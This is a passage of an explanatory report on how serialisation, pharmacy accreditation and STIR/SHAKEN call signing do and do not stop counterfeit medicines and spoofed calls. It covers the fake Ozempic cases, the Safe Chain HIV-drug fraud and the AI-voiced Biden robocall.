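The Commission set out to describe trends in falsified medicines and judge whether the directive had kept them out of the legal supply chain, but it could do neither with confidence. EMA had kept no separate records of falsified medicines before the rules came in, so there was no baseline. It counted 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016, but these were not confirmed, so comparing 30 with 11 does not establish a trend. Many hospitals had also not connected, and Greece and Italy had not yet joined.

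The Commission concluded that most known fakes turned up outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites, and that authorities dealt promptly with the few found inside it. It also thinks the rules make it harder and more expensive to get a fake into a pharmacy, which is plausible because a forger now needs valid numbers as well as convincing boxes. But every national authority that answered the consultants' survey thought its supply chain had been safe before the system existed. A low count of fakes could therefore mean that the system deters forgers, or that they were never much interested in European pharmacies.

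Independent research doesn't settle whether serial numbers keep fake medicines out of pharmacies. Melia, English and Naughton (2024), in *The impact of global falsified medicines regulation on healthcare stakeholders*, found 13 usable studies, 11 of them on the European directive. Most of the studies dealt with the costs of introducing the rules, particularly in hospital pharmacies. Melia and her co-authors concluded that such rules do not yet clearly achieve their main aim of strengthening the supply chain.

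### The American law and its deadlines

The United States chose a different design. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires each seller to give the buyer a record whenever a medicine changes hands. In the law's final stage, these records are electronic and list every pack's serial number. The buyer compares the list with the packs that arrive. If a pack looks suspicious, the buyer can ask the manufacturer whether it issued that number, and an investigator can trace the pack back from owner to owner.

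European pharmacists check a pack's serial number once, at the end of the chain, and the database does not record where the pack has been. The American system should show where it has been, but pharmacies don't have to mark the number as used when they dispense the medicine. Melia and colleagues point out that the law doesn't require a tamper seal either. If a criminal buys an American bottle back from a patient, the manufacturer will therefore still confirm the number as its own. Only the bottle's ownership history can reveal the resale, because the last legitimate owner on record would be another pharmacy.

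That depends on the history being available, and the final stage has come late. Pack-level exchange was due on 27 November 2023, ten years after the Act. Three months before the deadline, the FDA announced a one-year "stabilization period". Companies did not use the time well. *What does FDA's Small Dispenser Exemption really mean?* (Bolin, 2024) reported that, with about four months left, large pharmacies and health systems were receiving less than half the serial-number files they expected, and some were receiving 20 to 30%. The FDA then gave manufacturers, wholesalers and large pharmacies separate extensions, the last of which ended in November 2025.

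Small pharmacies have had longer to comply. In June 2024 the FDA exempted them until 27 November 2026. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency extended the exemption to 27 November 2027, four years after the original deadline. The FDA wants the time to study whether these pharmacies can manage electronic tracing. Its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner employs no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians. Suppliers are also exempt where their dealings with these pharmacies require it.

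Bolin explains that exempt small pharmacies must still buy only from authorised suppliers and must quarantine and investigate suspicious packs, which they may do by hand. But a criminal needs only a few customers who cannot check doubtful stock electronically, so the exemption leaves open the easiest place to sell it.

### Two kinds of fake Ozempic

In October 2023 European regulators found fake pens of Ozempic, the diabetes drug semaglutide, at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. Demand for the drug for weight loss had exceeded supply, so buyers had a reason to accept stock from unfamiliar sellers. EMA (2023) traced the pens to wholesalers in Austria and Germany. The pens had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, but scans showed that the serial numbers were inactive.

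EMA does not explain why the numbers were inactive. The most likely reason is that pharmacies had already dispensed the genuine packs. That would fit a Reuters report, carried by Lincoln Daily News as *European regulator warns EU, UK about fake Ozempic pens*, that the pens were fake but the packaging was genuine. If so, the forgers had collected used boxes, a fraud that marking numbers as used should catch.

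The scan could not show what was in the pens. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023) reports that a German official laboratory found insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin, instead of semaglutide. Injecting it by mistake can cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar. EMA found no evidence that legal pharmacies had dispensed any of the pens and had no reports of harm from them.

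This is the system's best-documented success, but licensed wholesalers had bought and resold the fakes, and the German and Austrian authorities formally censured the firms for not following required procedures. MHRA's *Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023) reports that two British wholesalers received pens from suppliers it describes as legitimate. Great Britain had left the European system at the end of 2020, so a routine scan at a pharmacy there would not have stopped them. The British regulator recalled and accounted for every pen before any reached a patient.

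The American case went worse. In December 2023 the FDA announced that it had seized thousands of units of counterfeit Ozempic from the legitimate supply chain and that more might still be on sale. It told pharmacies to look for one lot number and one serial number, so the forgers had apparently printed the same serial number on thousands of boxes. Under the European rules, the second box to reach a pharmacy counter would have raised an alert. American pharmacies do not mark numbers as used. Few wholesalers or pharmacies were comparing serial numbers electronically either, because the stabilization period had only just begun. The FDA knew of five adverse reactions, none serious.

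A serial number is little better than a printed logo if anyone can read it and no one marks it as used. In the American case, the number became useful only after someone had found the fake by other means, because pharmacies could then search their shelves for that number.

### Real bottles with false histories

The most damaging of the three cases involved no forged numbers. Two brothers, Patrick and Charles Boyd, owned Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. According to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, they paid more than $92.8 million for over 28,000 bottles of HIV medicine between April 2020 and September 2021, or about $3,300 each. They then sold them to pharmacies at a profit.

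Their suppliers had bought most of the bottles from patients on the street. One supplier testified that he removed the pharmacy labels and packed the bottles in cardboard boxes, some of them from the rubbish. He used a nappy box for one shipment. The Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted* describes another shipment, of about $500,000 worth of medicine, packed in a single box.

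The bottles came from Gilead Sciences, the manufacturer, so their packaging was real, but the paperwork was forged. American wholesalers at that time passed on a document that traced a drug's ownership back to the manufacturer. The indictment, as quoted by ArcaMax, alleges that false entries in these records made the drugs appear to have come "through the regulated supply chain". Safe Chain's customers trusted the papers because the company had the standing of a known and accountable wholesaler.

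Gilead's *Victim Impact Statement* (2026), a letter to the sentencing judge, describes resealed HIV medicine bottles with fake foil and the wrong pills inside, from headache tablets to high-dose antipsychotics. One patient testified that he had swallowed Seroquel, an antipsychotic, and lost consciousness for 24 hours. Gilead estimates that patients missed more than 28,000 months of treatment, one for each bottle. The estimate is rough because it assumes that everyone who sold a bottle went without the drug for a month. People who bought unopened bottles second-hand may well have received working medicine.

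A jury convicted the brothers in October 2025. In March 2026 the judge sentenced Charles to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18, and ordered them to forfeit $21.85 million. A third man, Adam Brosius, had pleaded guilty and received 97 months. Partnership for Safe Medicines, an American campaign group, lists the case as under appeal. Gilead had earlier sued a network of 140 companies and people in 13 states. Gilead alleged sales of 85,000 counterfeit bottles, according to the group's *Safe Chain settles unsafe med case*, and Safe Chain agreed to forfeit $2.7 million to settle its part of the suit.

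European rules would probably have exposed this scheme early. The patient's pharmacy would have marked the bottle as used, so a second pharmacy's scan would have raised an alert. If the first pharmacies had marked 90% of the 28,000 bottles, about 25,000 would have failed the second scan and about 2,800 would have passed. The Boyds would surely have changed their methods before that many alerts, perhaps by buying only bottles with active numbers, but that would have cut their supply drastically.

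It also matters who receives the warning. From August 2020 onwards, pharmacies complained to Safe Chain about wrong pills. The company's compliance director repeatedly raised concerns, but the brothers ignored her and failed to report numerous incidents to the FDA. For more than a year, the complaints went to the people best placed to suppress them. A European alert goes to the national verification organisation, which investigates it with the regulator's support, so a dishonest wholesaler can't suppress it.

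The complaints came from people who had looked at the goods and noticed dirty bottles, broken seals and unfamiliar pills, even though the paperwork seemed to be in order. A pharmacist who opens a bottle is using a crude form of content detection, and in this case it worked better than the channel.

Lori Mayall, who heads Gilead's anti-counterfeiting work, told the judge that the company still sees people buying HIV medicines from patients on a large scale to resell them. Electronic records for each bottle should make it harder to invent a false history, because an investigator can ask the supposed previous owner for a matching record. But small American pharmacies may keep using manual records until 27 November 2027, and Safe Chain's customers relied on records that its owners could forge.

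## Do verified-pharmacy programmes protect people who buy online?

A serial number protects a patient only if a pharmacist scans the pack, and no pharmacist does so when someone orders tablets from an unlicensed website. These buyers have to judge the seller instead. Verified-pharmacy programmes vet websites, and approved sites get a mark that buyers, search engines and payment firms can recognise.

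Most online pharmacies would fail the vetting. The US Trade Representative estimates that 96% of the world's 35,000 online pharmacies operate illegally, according to *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies* (Kurtenbach, 2025). *Using the advantages and avoiding the risks* (Persson, Troein and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of illegal sites at around 95%. These numbers have hardly changed in years. *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (Chesnes, Dai and Jin, 2014, revised 2018) cites the same 96% for November 2016, from the certification company LegitScript. The 96% reported in 2025 may be the old figure repeated.

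"Illegal" also covers very different sellers. Under LegitScript's criteria, it includes both a fraudster who ships chalk and a licensed Canadian pharmacy that posts genuine tablets to Ohio without an American licence. The estimate counts websites rather than orders, so it doesn't measure the chance that a typical order goes wrong.

### What the programmes vet

The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which represents the American state regulators, runs the best-known scheme. Its basic accreditation lasts a year and has ten standards. According to NABP's *How to Prepare for Healthcare Merchant Accreditation*, a pharmacy must submit its licences for every state, post a physical address and phone number, and make the ownership record of its web address public. Telemedicine firms, which connect patients with prescribers online, must also submit the prescribers' licences. A firm's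 partners must also meet the standards, so a website can't be accredited if an unlicensed pharmacy fills its orders.

An accredited firm can then apply for a web address ending in .pharmacy. According to NABP's *Pharmacy Registry*, the association emails the firm an electronic token, which the firm uses to register the address with an approved registrar.

In the European Union, each national regulator keeps a register of the retailers that may sell medicines online, and since July 2015 every one of them has had to display a common logo with its country's flag. The logo covers more than pharmacies. When the EU adopted it, the British group Pharmacy Voice complained that it did not distinguish pharmacies from other retailers, according to Chemist+Druggist's *Anti-counterfeit logo 'could mislead consumers'*. Being on a register doesn't guarantee good practice either. *Online availability of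 antibiotics from within the UK* reports that only 72% of the online pharmacies inspected by Britain's pharmacy regulator met all its standards.

Certification also controls pharmacies' access to customers. NABP says its accreditation satisfies the advertising rules of platforms including Google, Bing, Yahoo!, Reddit, TikTok, Snapchat and X. Visa and Mastercard accept either NABP accreditation or LegitScript certification for pharmacies that take card payments online. Buyers benefit from these rules even if they don't know about them.

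### Checking a seal that anyone can copy

A criminal can paste a copy of a logo onto any page, so the EU made its pharmacy logo a link. The European Commission advises buyers to trust the logo only if clicking it takes them to the pharmacy's entry on the national register. A careful forger could link the copy to an imitation register, so it is safer not to start from the seller's page. The European Medicines Agency's *Buying medicines online* lists the addresses of the real registers, where a buyer can look for the seller. This is the same precaution as calling a finance director on the number in the staff directory. Comparing the web address in the register with the one in the browser also guards against clones that use a real pharmacy's name. The agency's list still has no register for Greece, Luxembourg, Romania or Liechtenstein.

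The .pharmacy address is harder to copy because the seal is part of the address. NABP's *Why do I need to obtain a .pharmacy domain* calls it "fraud-proof", which is fair for registration, since a criminal can't register one without a token. He can still register an ordinary address containing the word "pharmacy" and hope buyers don't notice the difference. American buyers can also look a seller up on NABP's or LegitScript's own website, as Pharmacy Times recommends.

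Few people seem to know enough to do any of this. *The benefits of online access to prescription medicines* (Jervelund, Basalisco and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 5,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden in autumn 2023, in which 77% had never heard of the EU logo. Everyone in the sample had shopped online in the past year, so awareness among all Europeans may be lower still. Amazon funded the study, which argues for more online sales, but low awareness of the logo does little to support that argument.

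Another survey showed Italian and Spanish consumers a mixture of legal and illegal advertisements for medicines. They recognised 63% of the legal ones but only 43% of the illegal ones in Italy and 42% in Spain, according to Medical Xpress (2024). Assuming everyone had to answer either "legal" or "illegal", they also called 37% of the legal advertisements illegal, so they could barely tell the two apart. The absence of a health ministry label influenced their decisions most. A copied label can easily fool people who look for one but don't check it.

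### Testing the tablets

In *In Whom We Trust*, Roger Bate, Ginger Zhe Jin and Aparna Mathur (2012) tested whether a website's certification is evidence about the drugs it sells. They ordered five popular brand-name prescription drugs from three groups of websites. The first group had approval from NABP or LegitScript, which accept only American sites. The second had approval only from PharmacyChecker, a company that also certifies foreign pharmacies, or from the trade association of Canada's online pharmacies. The third had no certification. An early version of the study, *Unveiling the Mystery of Online Pharmacies*, gives the number of websites in each group.

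| | Approved American sites | Certified sites, mostly foreign | Uncertified sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Samples that failed the test | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Price compared with approved American sites | – | 49% lower | 55% lower |

The researchers tested the samples with a Raman spectrometer, a laser device of the kind drug inspectors use. They ordered only brand-name drugs because a legitimate generic can contain different dyes and binding agents, which change the reading. Of the 365 samples that arrived, 37 were not the product ordered and could not be tested. Of the other 328, only eight failed, all of them Viagra from uncertified sites.

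Sites with either kind of certificate therefore seem to have been safer, though the uncertified sites mostly sold real drugs. The test doesn't establish whether a tablet dissolves properly, and it covered only ten uncertified sites out of tens of thousands. The results are also more than a decade old and concern tablets, which are easier to store and ship than today's injectable drugs.

NABP and LegitScript would reject most of the sites in the middle column, and the FDA tells Americans to avoid them, yet every testable sample from these sites was genuine and cost about half as much. Bate and colleagues concluded that a blanket ban on foreign sites could deny people large savings.

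Of 2,522 people surveyed through RxRights, a non-profit concerned with drug prices, about 62% bought drugs online, and 41% of those buyers checked with a certifier. The respondents were unusually motivated shoppers, so the share who check is probably lower among all online buyers.

### Google's advertising ban

Search engines created a natural experiment when they changed which pharmacies could advertise to Americans. Until 2010 Google accepted pharmacies that PharmacyChecker had approved, although some uncertified sites got through. In February 2010 it announced that it would accept only NABP-certified pharmacies. Bing and Yahoo! followed in June. In August 2011 Google forfeited $500 million to settle a Justice Department case over the earlier advertisements.

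The ban applied only to paid links, so Chesnes, Dai and Jin could see whether people who no longer saw a pharmacy's advertisement looked for that pharmacy in the ordinary search results. They used monthly data for September 2008 to September 2012 from comScore, which tracks the browsing of about a million American households.

Clicks on a pharmacy might have changed even without the ban, so the researchers built a comparison for each pharmacy from health websites that the ban didn't affect. Suppose a pharmacy got 1,000 unpaid clicks a month before the ban, and two health sites got 800 and 1,200. An equal mix of the two also gives 1,000. If the mix gives 1,100 after the ban and the pharmacy gets 2,000, the estimated effect is 900 extra clicks. The real mixtures had to match the pharmacy's clicks over the whole period before the ban. To check whether chance could explain the results, the researchers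 repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random sets of unaffected websites.

Paid clicks on the banned pharmacies fell to almost nothing. The typical site certified by PharmacyChecker or the Canadian association then gained 954 unpaid clicks a month, equal to 44% of all its search clicks before the ban. These sites had got about 66% of their clicks from advertisements. The ban therefore cut their search traffic by roughly a fifth, though this estimate mixes an average with a median. The uncertified sites made no significant gain, and the number with any recorded clicks fell from 135 to 70.

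The uncertified sites may just have ranked too low for anyone to find them, but Chesnes and colleagues saw a similar contrast among sites that had received similar numbers of unpaid clicks before the ban. They think buyers had also become more worried about safety. Monthly searches for NABP and its accreditation scheme rose from 6,895 to 27,098 over the period, and those for LegitScript rose from 18 to 1,275.

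A seal helps the buyers who look for it, while Google's rule changed what everyone who searched there saw, including people who had never heard of NABP. That is a strong argument for putting the duty on intermediaries, but weaker evidence of safety, because the study measured clicks, not purchases or injuries. Most of the advertising that disappeared came from certified sites, the group whose drugs had all passed the Raman test. Uncertified sites had got only 27% of their clicks from advertisements, and a few kept advertising by describing themselves as sellers of nutritional supplements. The data also left out anyone who reached a pharmacy directly or through a bookmark.

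### Why buyers leave the verified channel

Many people who end up on an illegal site were not looking for a legal one, most often because of price. Chesnes and colleagues report that 91% of those in the RxRights survey who bought from foreign websites mentioned cost, although most respondents had some insurance.

Some buyers lack a prescription, and a better seal won't bring them back because certified pharmacies have to turn them away. When NABP reviewed 7,430 online pharmacies in 2010, 84% of those it did not recommend sold drugs without a valid prescription, which is what attracts some buyers. Others are embarrassed and expect fewer questions online than at a pharmacy counter. The only fakes in the audit were Viagra, which suggests that forgers know this market well.

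Some patients have no verified channel to use. Jervelund and colleagues report that only eight EU countries allow pharmacies to sell prescription medicines online. In the other 19, a patient who wants to order blood-pressure tablets from home cannot find a legal seller in that country, however carefully he checks for the logo. They suggest that legal sales would draw customers away from criminals, which is plausible, but their survey did not test it and the study's sponsor has an interest in that conclusion.

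### Weight-loss injections

All of these pressures apply to semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, and to similar drugs such as Mounjaro. They are expensive, insurers often don't cover them for weight loss, and demand has at times exceeded supply. Some buyers are also ashamed to ask a doctor. A report described by Storyfa found that such drugs rose from 1.1% of sales through illegal online pharmacies in 2019 to more than 7% in 2023.

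A *JAMA Network* study of 317 online pharmacies found that about 42% were selling semaglutide illegally. The researchers placed six test orders with sites on NABP's list of sellers to avoid, so buyers who checked the list would have been warned. According to NABP, three sent a product, and one of those contained endotoxin, a bacterial poison. The other three sent nothing and demanded more money, supposedly to clear customs.

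AI has made fraudulent sales pitches more convincing. Mueller (2026), in *Looking for GLP-1 Weight-Loss Drugs Online?*, describes AI-generated videos of celebrities, fake endorsements from doctors and look-alike pharmacy websites used to sell fraudulent or unsafe weight-loss pills. She writes for PharmacyChecker, which stands to benefit when buyers worry about uncertified sites. Copying a website was easy before AI, so the main change is probably that a fraudster can now invent a doctor for each advertisement at little cost.

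The National Pharmacy Association's *One in 10 online pharmacies have websites or social media cloned* (April 2026) described criminals who reposted real pharmacists' health videos to sell counterfeit injections. A deepfake detector would not flag these videos because they are real. Checking whether the seller is on a register would work against both stolen videos and deepfakes.

The association, which represents British pharmacies, surveyed 100 online pharmacies. That is about a quarter of the national total, according to Clarke, who reported the survey for the broadcaster LBC. One in ten said criminals had cloned its website or social media presence in the past year. One pharmacy found out when a patient came to it about a Mounjaro pen that had not helped her lose weight. She had bought it from the clone for a quarter of the market price. Some of the fake sellers displayed the regulators'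 logos.

British buyers have a harder time checking online pharmacies than EU buyers do, because Britain gave up the EU's common logo after Brexit. The pharmacy regulator's own logo is voluntary. In the 2023 part of the antibiotics study, every website was registered but some didn't show the logo, so a missing logo is not a sign of fraud. The association wants the government to bring back the EU-style logo and list of sellers, and to introduce a .pharmacy address. NABP already runs one and accepts applicants worldwide, but British patients would have to know that an honest pharmacy should have it.

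A company whose identity has been verified can also mislead patients about what is in the vial. During the shortages many American telehealth companies sold compounded versions, which a pharmacy mixes itself and the FDA does not review. By April 2026 the agency had sent warning letters to 30 of these companies over misleading claims, such as implying that their product was the same as the approved one, according to Drug Topics' *One in 10 Online Pharmacies Found Website Cloned for Counterfeit GLP-1s* (2026). NABP may refuse accreditation to a pharmacy with an unresolved warning letter about compounding, but that protects patients only after the FDA has acted.

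TikTok and Snapchat accept NABP's certificate for paid advertisements, but a cloned account can reach patients through ordinary posts, which the advertising rules don't cover. Of the pharmacies in the British survey, 96% thought social media companies responded inadequately to reports of cloning. Payment rules could stop a clone that never buys an advertisement, but only if it takes cards and describes its business honestly to its card processor. A seller that asks for a bank transfer avoids that check as well.

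## Signed phone calls and the fake Biden robocall

A buyer who doubts an online pharmacy can look it up before paying, but someone answering a phone has only a few seconds and the number on the screen. Scammers can make the phone display a number they have no right to use, which is known as spoofing. Since June 2021, US rules have required most phone companies to sign the caller's number so that the company at the other end can check it. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. The caller's own carrier, which earns money from the call, vouches for the caller, rather than an outside body like a pharmacy board.

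### Who signs and what they assert

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, describes how carriers sign calls in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules. When a customer dials, her carrier creates a short record containing the carrier's name, the number the call will display and a letter (A, B or C). The carrier signs the record and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can use the result to help decide whether to connect the call, label it as probable spam or block it.

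The letter is the attestation, the carrier's statement of how much it knows about the caller and the number.

| Level | Carrier put the call on the network | Carrier can identify its customer | Carrier has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No |

Carriers typically use level C for calls that reach them from abroad, where they have no relationship with the caller.

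As with any signed record, the statement inside can be wrong, since a carrier that writes "A" without checking anything still produces a valid signature. The "customer" may also be a reseller, several companies removed from the person speaking. The letter concerns only the number, so a fraudster who rents a number in his own name can properly receive level A, whatever he says and whoever's voice he uses.

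The technical standard lets each carrier decide what counts as a right to use a number, on the theory that a careless carrier will damage its reputation. But the people who answer the calls rarely know which carrier signed them, and a strict carrier may lose business to a lax one. Numeracle, a company that works to verify callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Numeracle has a commercial interest in that argument, but carriers do have a conflict of interest, because they collect the revenue from bad calls while the harm usually falls on other carriers' customers.

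### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls with a recorded message in an AI clone of President Biden's voice. The message dismissed Republican efforts to attract Democratic voters as "a bunch of malarkey", told listeners to save their vote for November, and claimed that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. The FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a notice proposing a fine, reproduces the message.

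The displayed number made the message more believable. It belonged to the household of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was treasurer of a group urging Democrats to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Neither the former chair nor their spouse was involved in the calls, and the former chair complained to the state attorney general the next day.

The political consultant Steve Kramer ordered the calls and hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of a sister company, Life Corporation. Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put 3,978 of them on the public network and signed every one at level A.

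Lingo first told the FCC that a switch had inadvertently signed the calls at level A. Later it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. Its evidence was a one-page tick-box form from July 2021, in which Life promised to identify its own customers and confirm their links to the numbers they used. Lingo had also researched Life in the past and had carried its calls for 16 years, but it did not check whether anyone at Life, or any of its clients, could use this number.

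Level B would have been the accurate mark, since Lingo knew its customer but had not verified the number. Level B probably would not have stopped the calls, because most calls with that mark are ordinary and a receiving carrier that blocked them all would soon get complaints from its customers. To stop the calls, Lingo would have had to check the number before putting them on the network.

The FCC verified 2,000 of the calls and proposed a fine of $1,000 for each, or $2 million. The law allowed up to $24,496 per violation, or about $49 million in total. Shortly before the FCC published the notice, Lingo disclosed that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life showing the operative's number. That is more than Life had reported for the whole campaign, and the FCC had no time to check the figure.

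In August 2024 the FCC and Lingo settled for $1 million, about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls. The FCC's settlement order, also titled *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), imposes vetting duties as well. Lingo may give level A only to calls that show a number it assigned to the caller itself. It must collect records of a business customer's legal name, address and good standing, and confirm that no court or regulator has found the customer in breach of robocall law. Before passing on another carrier's calls, it must confirm that over the past year the carrier has answered requests to trace suspicious calls. It may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for calls. The duties expire in August 2027 unless the FCC extends them for a breach.

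The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

### What level A is worth

In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), robocalls, or automated calls, made up 3.2% of all calls, 1.6% of calls signed at level A, 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C.

Of 1,000 calls of all kinds, 32 are robocalls and 968 are not, so the odds of a robocall are about 1 to 30. Of 1,000 calls at level A, 16 are robocalls and 984 are not, so the odds are about 1 to 62. A level A mark roughly halves the odds, a level B mark raises them by about a fifth, and a level C mark multiplies them by about two and a half.

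Halving the odds is useful to software that combines many clues, but it gives a person only weak assurance. If someone has other reasons to think a call is as likely as not to be a robocall, learning that it has level A should lower her estimate only to about one in three, assuming the same ratio holds.

The figures also measure robocalls rather than deception. A pharmacy's automated reminder can count as a robocall, while a fraudster who rings pensioners one at a time with a cloned voice may not. TransNexus sells signing and robocall-prevention software and collects its data from carriers that use it, so the figures may not represent the whole network.

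TransNexus's figures don't allow a reliable estimate of the robocall rate for unsigned calls. It reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, but its shares for the three levels (33.8%, 5.7% and 8.0%) add up to only 47.5%, leaving 7.3 points unexplained.

In August 2026 the ten signers with the highest robocall percentages gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. Across all carriers the share was between 62% and 71%, depending on which of the two totals one uses, so the worst carriers use level A roughly as often as others do. The share for the worst ten has fallen from 89.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and 88.1% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*.

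The FCC has collected other evidence of false attestations, mostly from companies with an interest in the outcome. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had level A or B. The level B attestations were not necessarily false, because a carrier can honestly give level B without having verified the number. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyses calls for carriers, did a cleaner test using calls that showed invalid numbers, which no customer can have a right to use. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave level A to about 8% of these calls, and the other carriers gave it to 57%.

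### Calls that arrive unsigned

Signing works only on networks that carry calls as internet data. Many carriers still have older equipment that can't pass on the signed record, so a call loses its record if it passes through even one old exchange. In 2025 about 85% of calls between the largest carriers arrived signed, compared with 17.5% of calls between small carriers. Seth Walton, a manager at TNS, says smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus".

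A call from a dentist whose local phone company uses old equipment looks the same to the receiving carrier as a call from a scammer who has avoided signing, so a missing signature is as weak a clue for calls as it is for photographs. Some carriers may also exploit this gap deliberately, and the FCC wants to ban routing calls in ways intended to strip the signature.

The share of calls that arrive signed has risen quickly. TransNexus recorded 38.0% in September 2025, 44.4% in December and 54.8% in August 2026, the highest it has seen. Nearly half still arrive without a signature for the receiving carrier to check.

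### Traceback and blocking

Defenders of STIR/SHAKEN argue that it mainly helps by making illegal calls easier to trace, a benefit the public doesn't see. Investigators can start with the carrier that delivered a call and ask each carrier in turn where it got the call. A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the carrier that vouched for the call. An industry body, the Industry Traceback Group, runs these searches and had identified Lingo as the originating carrier by 31 January 2024, ten days after the New Hampshire calls. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop and announced that other carriers could block all of its traffic if it didn't deal with the problem within 48 hours.

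The FCC states that traceback relies on signatures only "in part", and investigators can also trace unsigned calls. The FCC (2024) reports that its actions against particular campaigns cut car-warranty scam calls by 99% and student-loan scam calls by 88% in a month, but it does not estimate how much signing contributed.

Software that blocks or labels calls also uses attestations, alongside other evidence. For this software, the signer's identity may be more useful than the attestation level. In August 2026, 69% of level C calls from the ten worst signers were robocalls, about nine times the rate for all level C calls. Part of that gap exists because TransNexus chose the ten by their robocall percentages. A receiving carrier would have to rely on the previous month's records, which may not match signers' current behaviour. TransNexus recommends judging calls by their signers' records, an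 approach known as signer reputation.

A small number of carriers may account for most illegal calls. David Frankel, who runs the conferencing company ZipDX, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company had analysed. Nearly 10,900 carriers are on the FCC's robocall register, so those 25 are about a quarter of one percent of the total.

A carrier needs a token from the system's administrator to get a signing certificate, and an industry organisation called the Governance Authority sets the rules for revoking tokens. The Authority has rarely expelled a carrier. Except where the FCC had acted first, it has permanently revoked tokens only from carriers that failed to pay their fees or to supply the revenue data used to calculate those fees. It says that some carriers accused of false attestations corrected their practices, either before it revoked their tokens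 or in time to get them back. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has also never removed a company that issues certificates. It has no conflict-of-interest policy for certificate issuers that are also carriers, so these companies can certify themselves or their affiliates.

### The proposals of May 2026

On 20 May 2026 the FCC proposed writing the attestation levels into its own rules and specifying what counts as verifying a number. A carrier could give level A if it had itself assigned the number to the customer, or if the customer presented a "delegate certificate", a cryptographic proof from the carrier that had assigned it. Lingo's tick-box form would not qualify as verification.

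Every carrier would also have to vet the carriers that send it calls, known as its upstream providers. Existing rules require "reasonable and effective steps" but leave the method to the carrier. The proposal lists minimum checks, such as identifying anyone who owns 10% or more of the company, confirming a real business address, asking about investigations in the past five years, and monitoring the calls. A carrier would have to refuse or cut off a suspect provider. The FCC thinks this is more practical than imposing equally strict checks on callers, because there are about 11,000 carriers but 471 million phone lines.

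Under the third change, carriers would have to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The FCC's *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026) adds that carriers in the middle would have to sign any unsigned call they receive. More calls would then be signed, but the signatures would add little information, because a carrier in the middle usually knows nothing about the caller and could give only level C. If blocking software treats level C as suspicious, it will penalise more honest callers. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, has warned the FCC that its users' calls may receive level C and that carriers may block them as a result.

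The stricter test would make a level A rating more trustworthy, but it might not have stopped the New Hampshire calls, since Lingo could still have sent them at level B. The proposals also leave the carrier's income dependent on the callers it vets. Numeracle argues that originating carriers can't be trusted to do the vetting. An independent vetter would also need to be paid, but if it charged for each check, its income wouldn't depend on the number of calls.

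### Since May

The proposals were still out for comment in September 2026. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen 'Know Your Upstream Provider'* (2026) reports that 49 attorneys general backed the vetting rules and asked for more frequent reviews. The vetting rules would take effect at least a year after the FCC adopted them.

In September the FCC also proposed a scorecard of how well carriers deal with illegal robocalls, according to Keith (2026) in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*. If the scorecard names carriers, it could give them more reason to protect their reputations. On 19 November the commission voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*.

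The FCC has also considered loosening a rule that affects calls like Kramer's. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) describes a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial or recorded voices without prior consent. If the FCC agreed, some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but voters would get used to hearing artificial voices from campaigns, which would make a fraudulent one less conspicuous.

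The toughest recent action enforced traceback rules. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November the FCC banned eight carriers from connecting to US networks because they had ignored repeated requests to trace calls. Other carriers had two days to stop accepting their traffic. A carrier that kept giving level A to spoofed calls would have escaped that ban if it had answered every request within the required 24 hours.

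## How web certificates, verified badges and signed software have failed

The carrier Lingo put valid signatures on the fake Biden calls without ever checking who was entitled to use the number. Careless vetting is one of four ways a trusted channel can fail. An attacker can also break into the authenticator, or take over a trusted publisher's systems and send out malicious material with a valid signature. Finally, a genuine source can deceive people on purpose.

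### A break-in at DigiNotar

A browser will accept a certificate for Gmail from any authority on its trust list, so one authority with poor security can endanger every website. In 2011 that authority was DigiNotar, a Dutch company that also issued certificates for government services.

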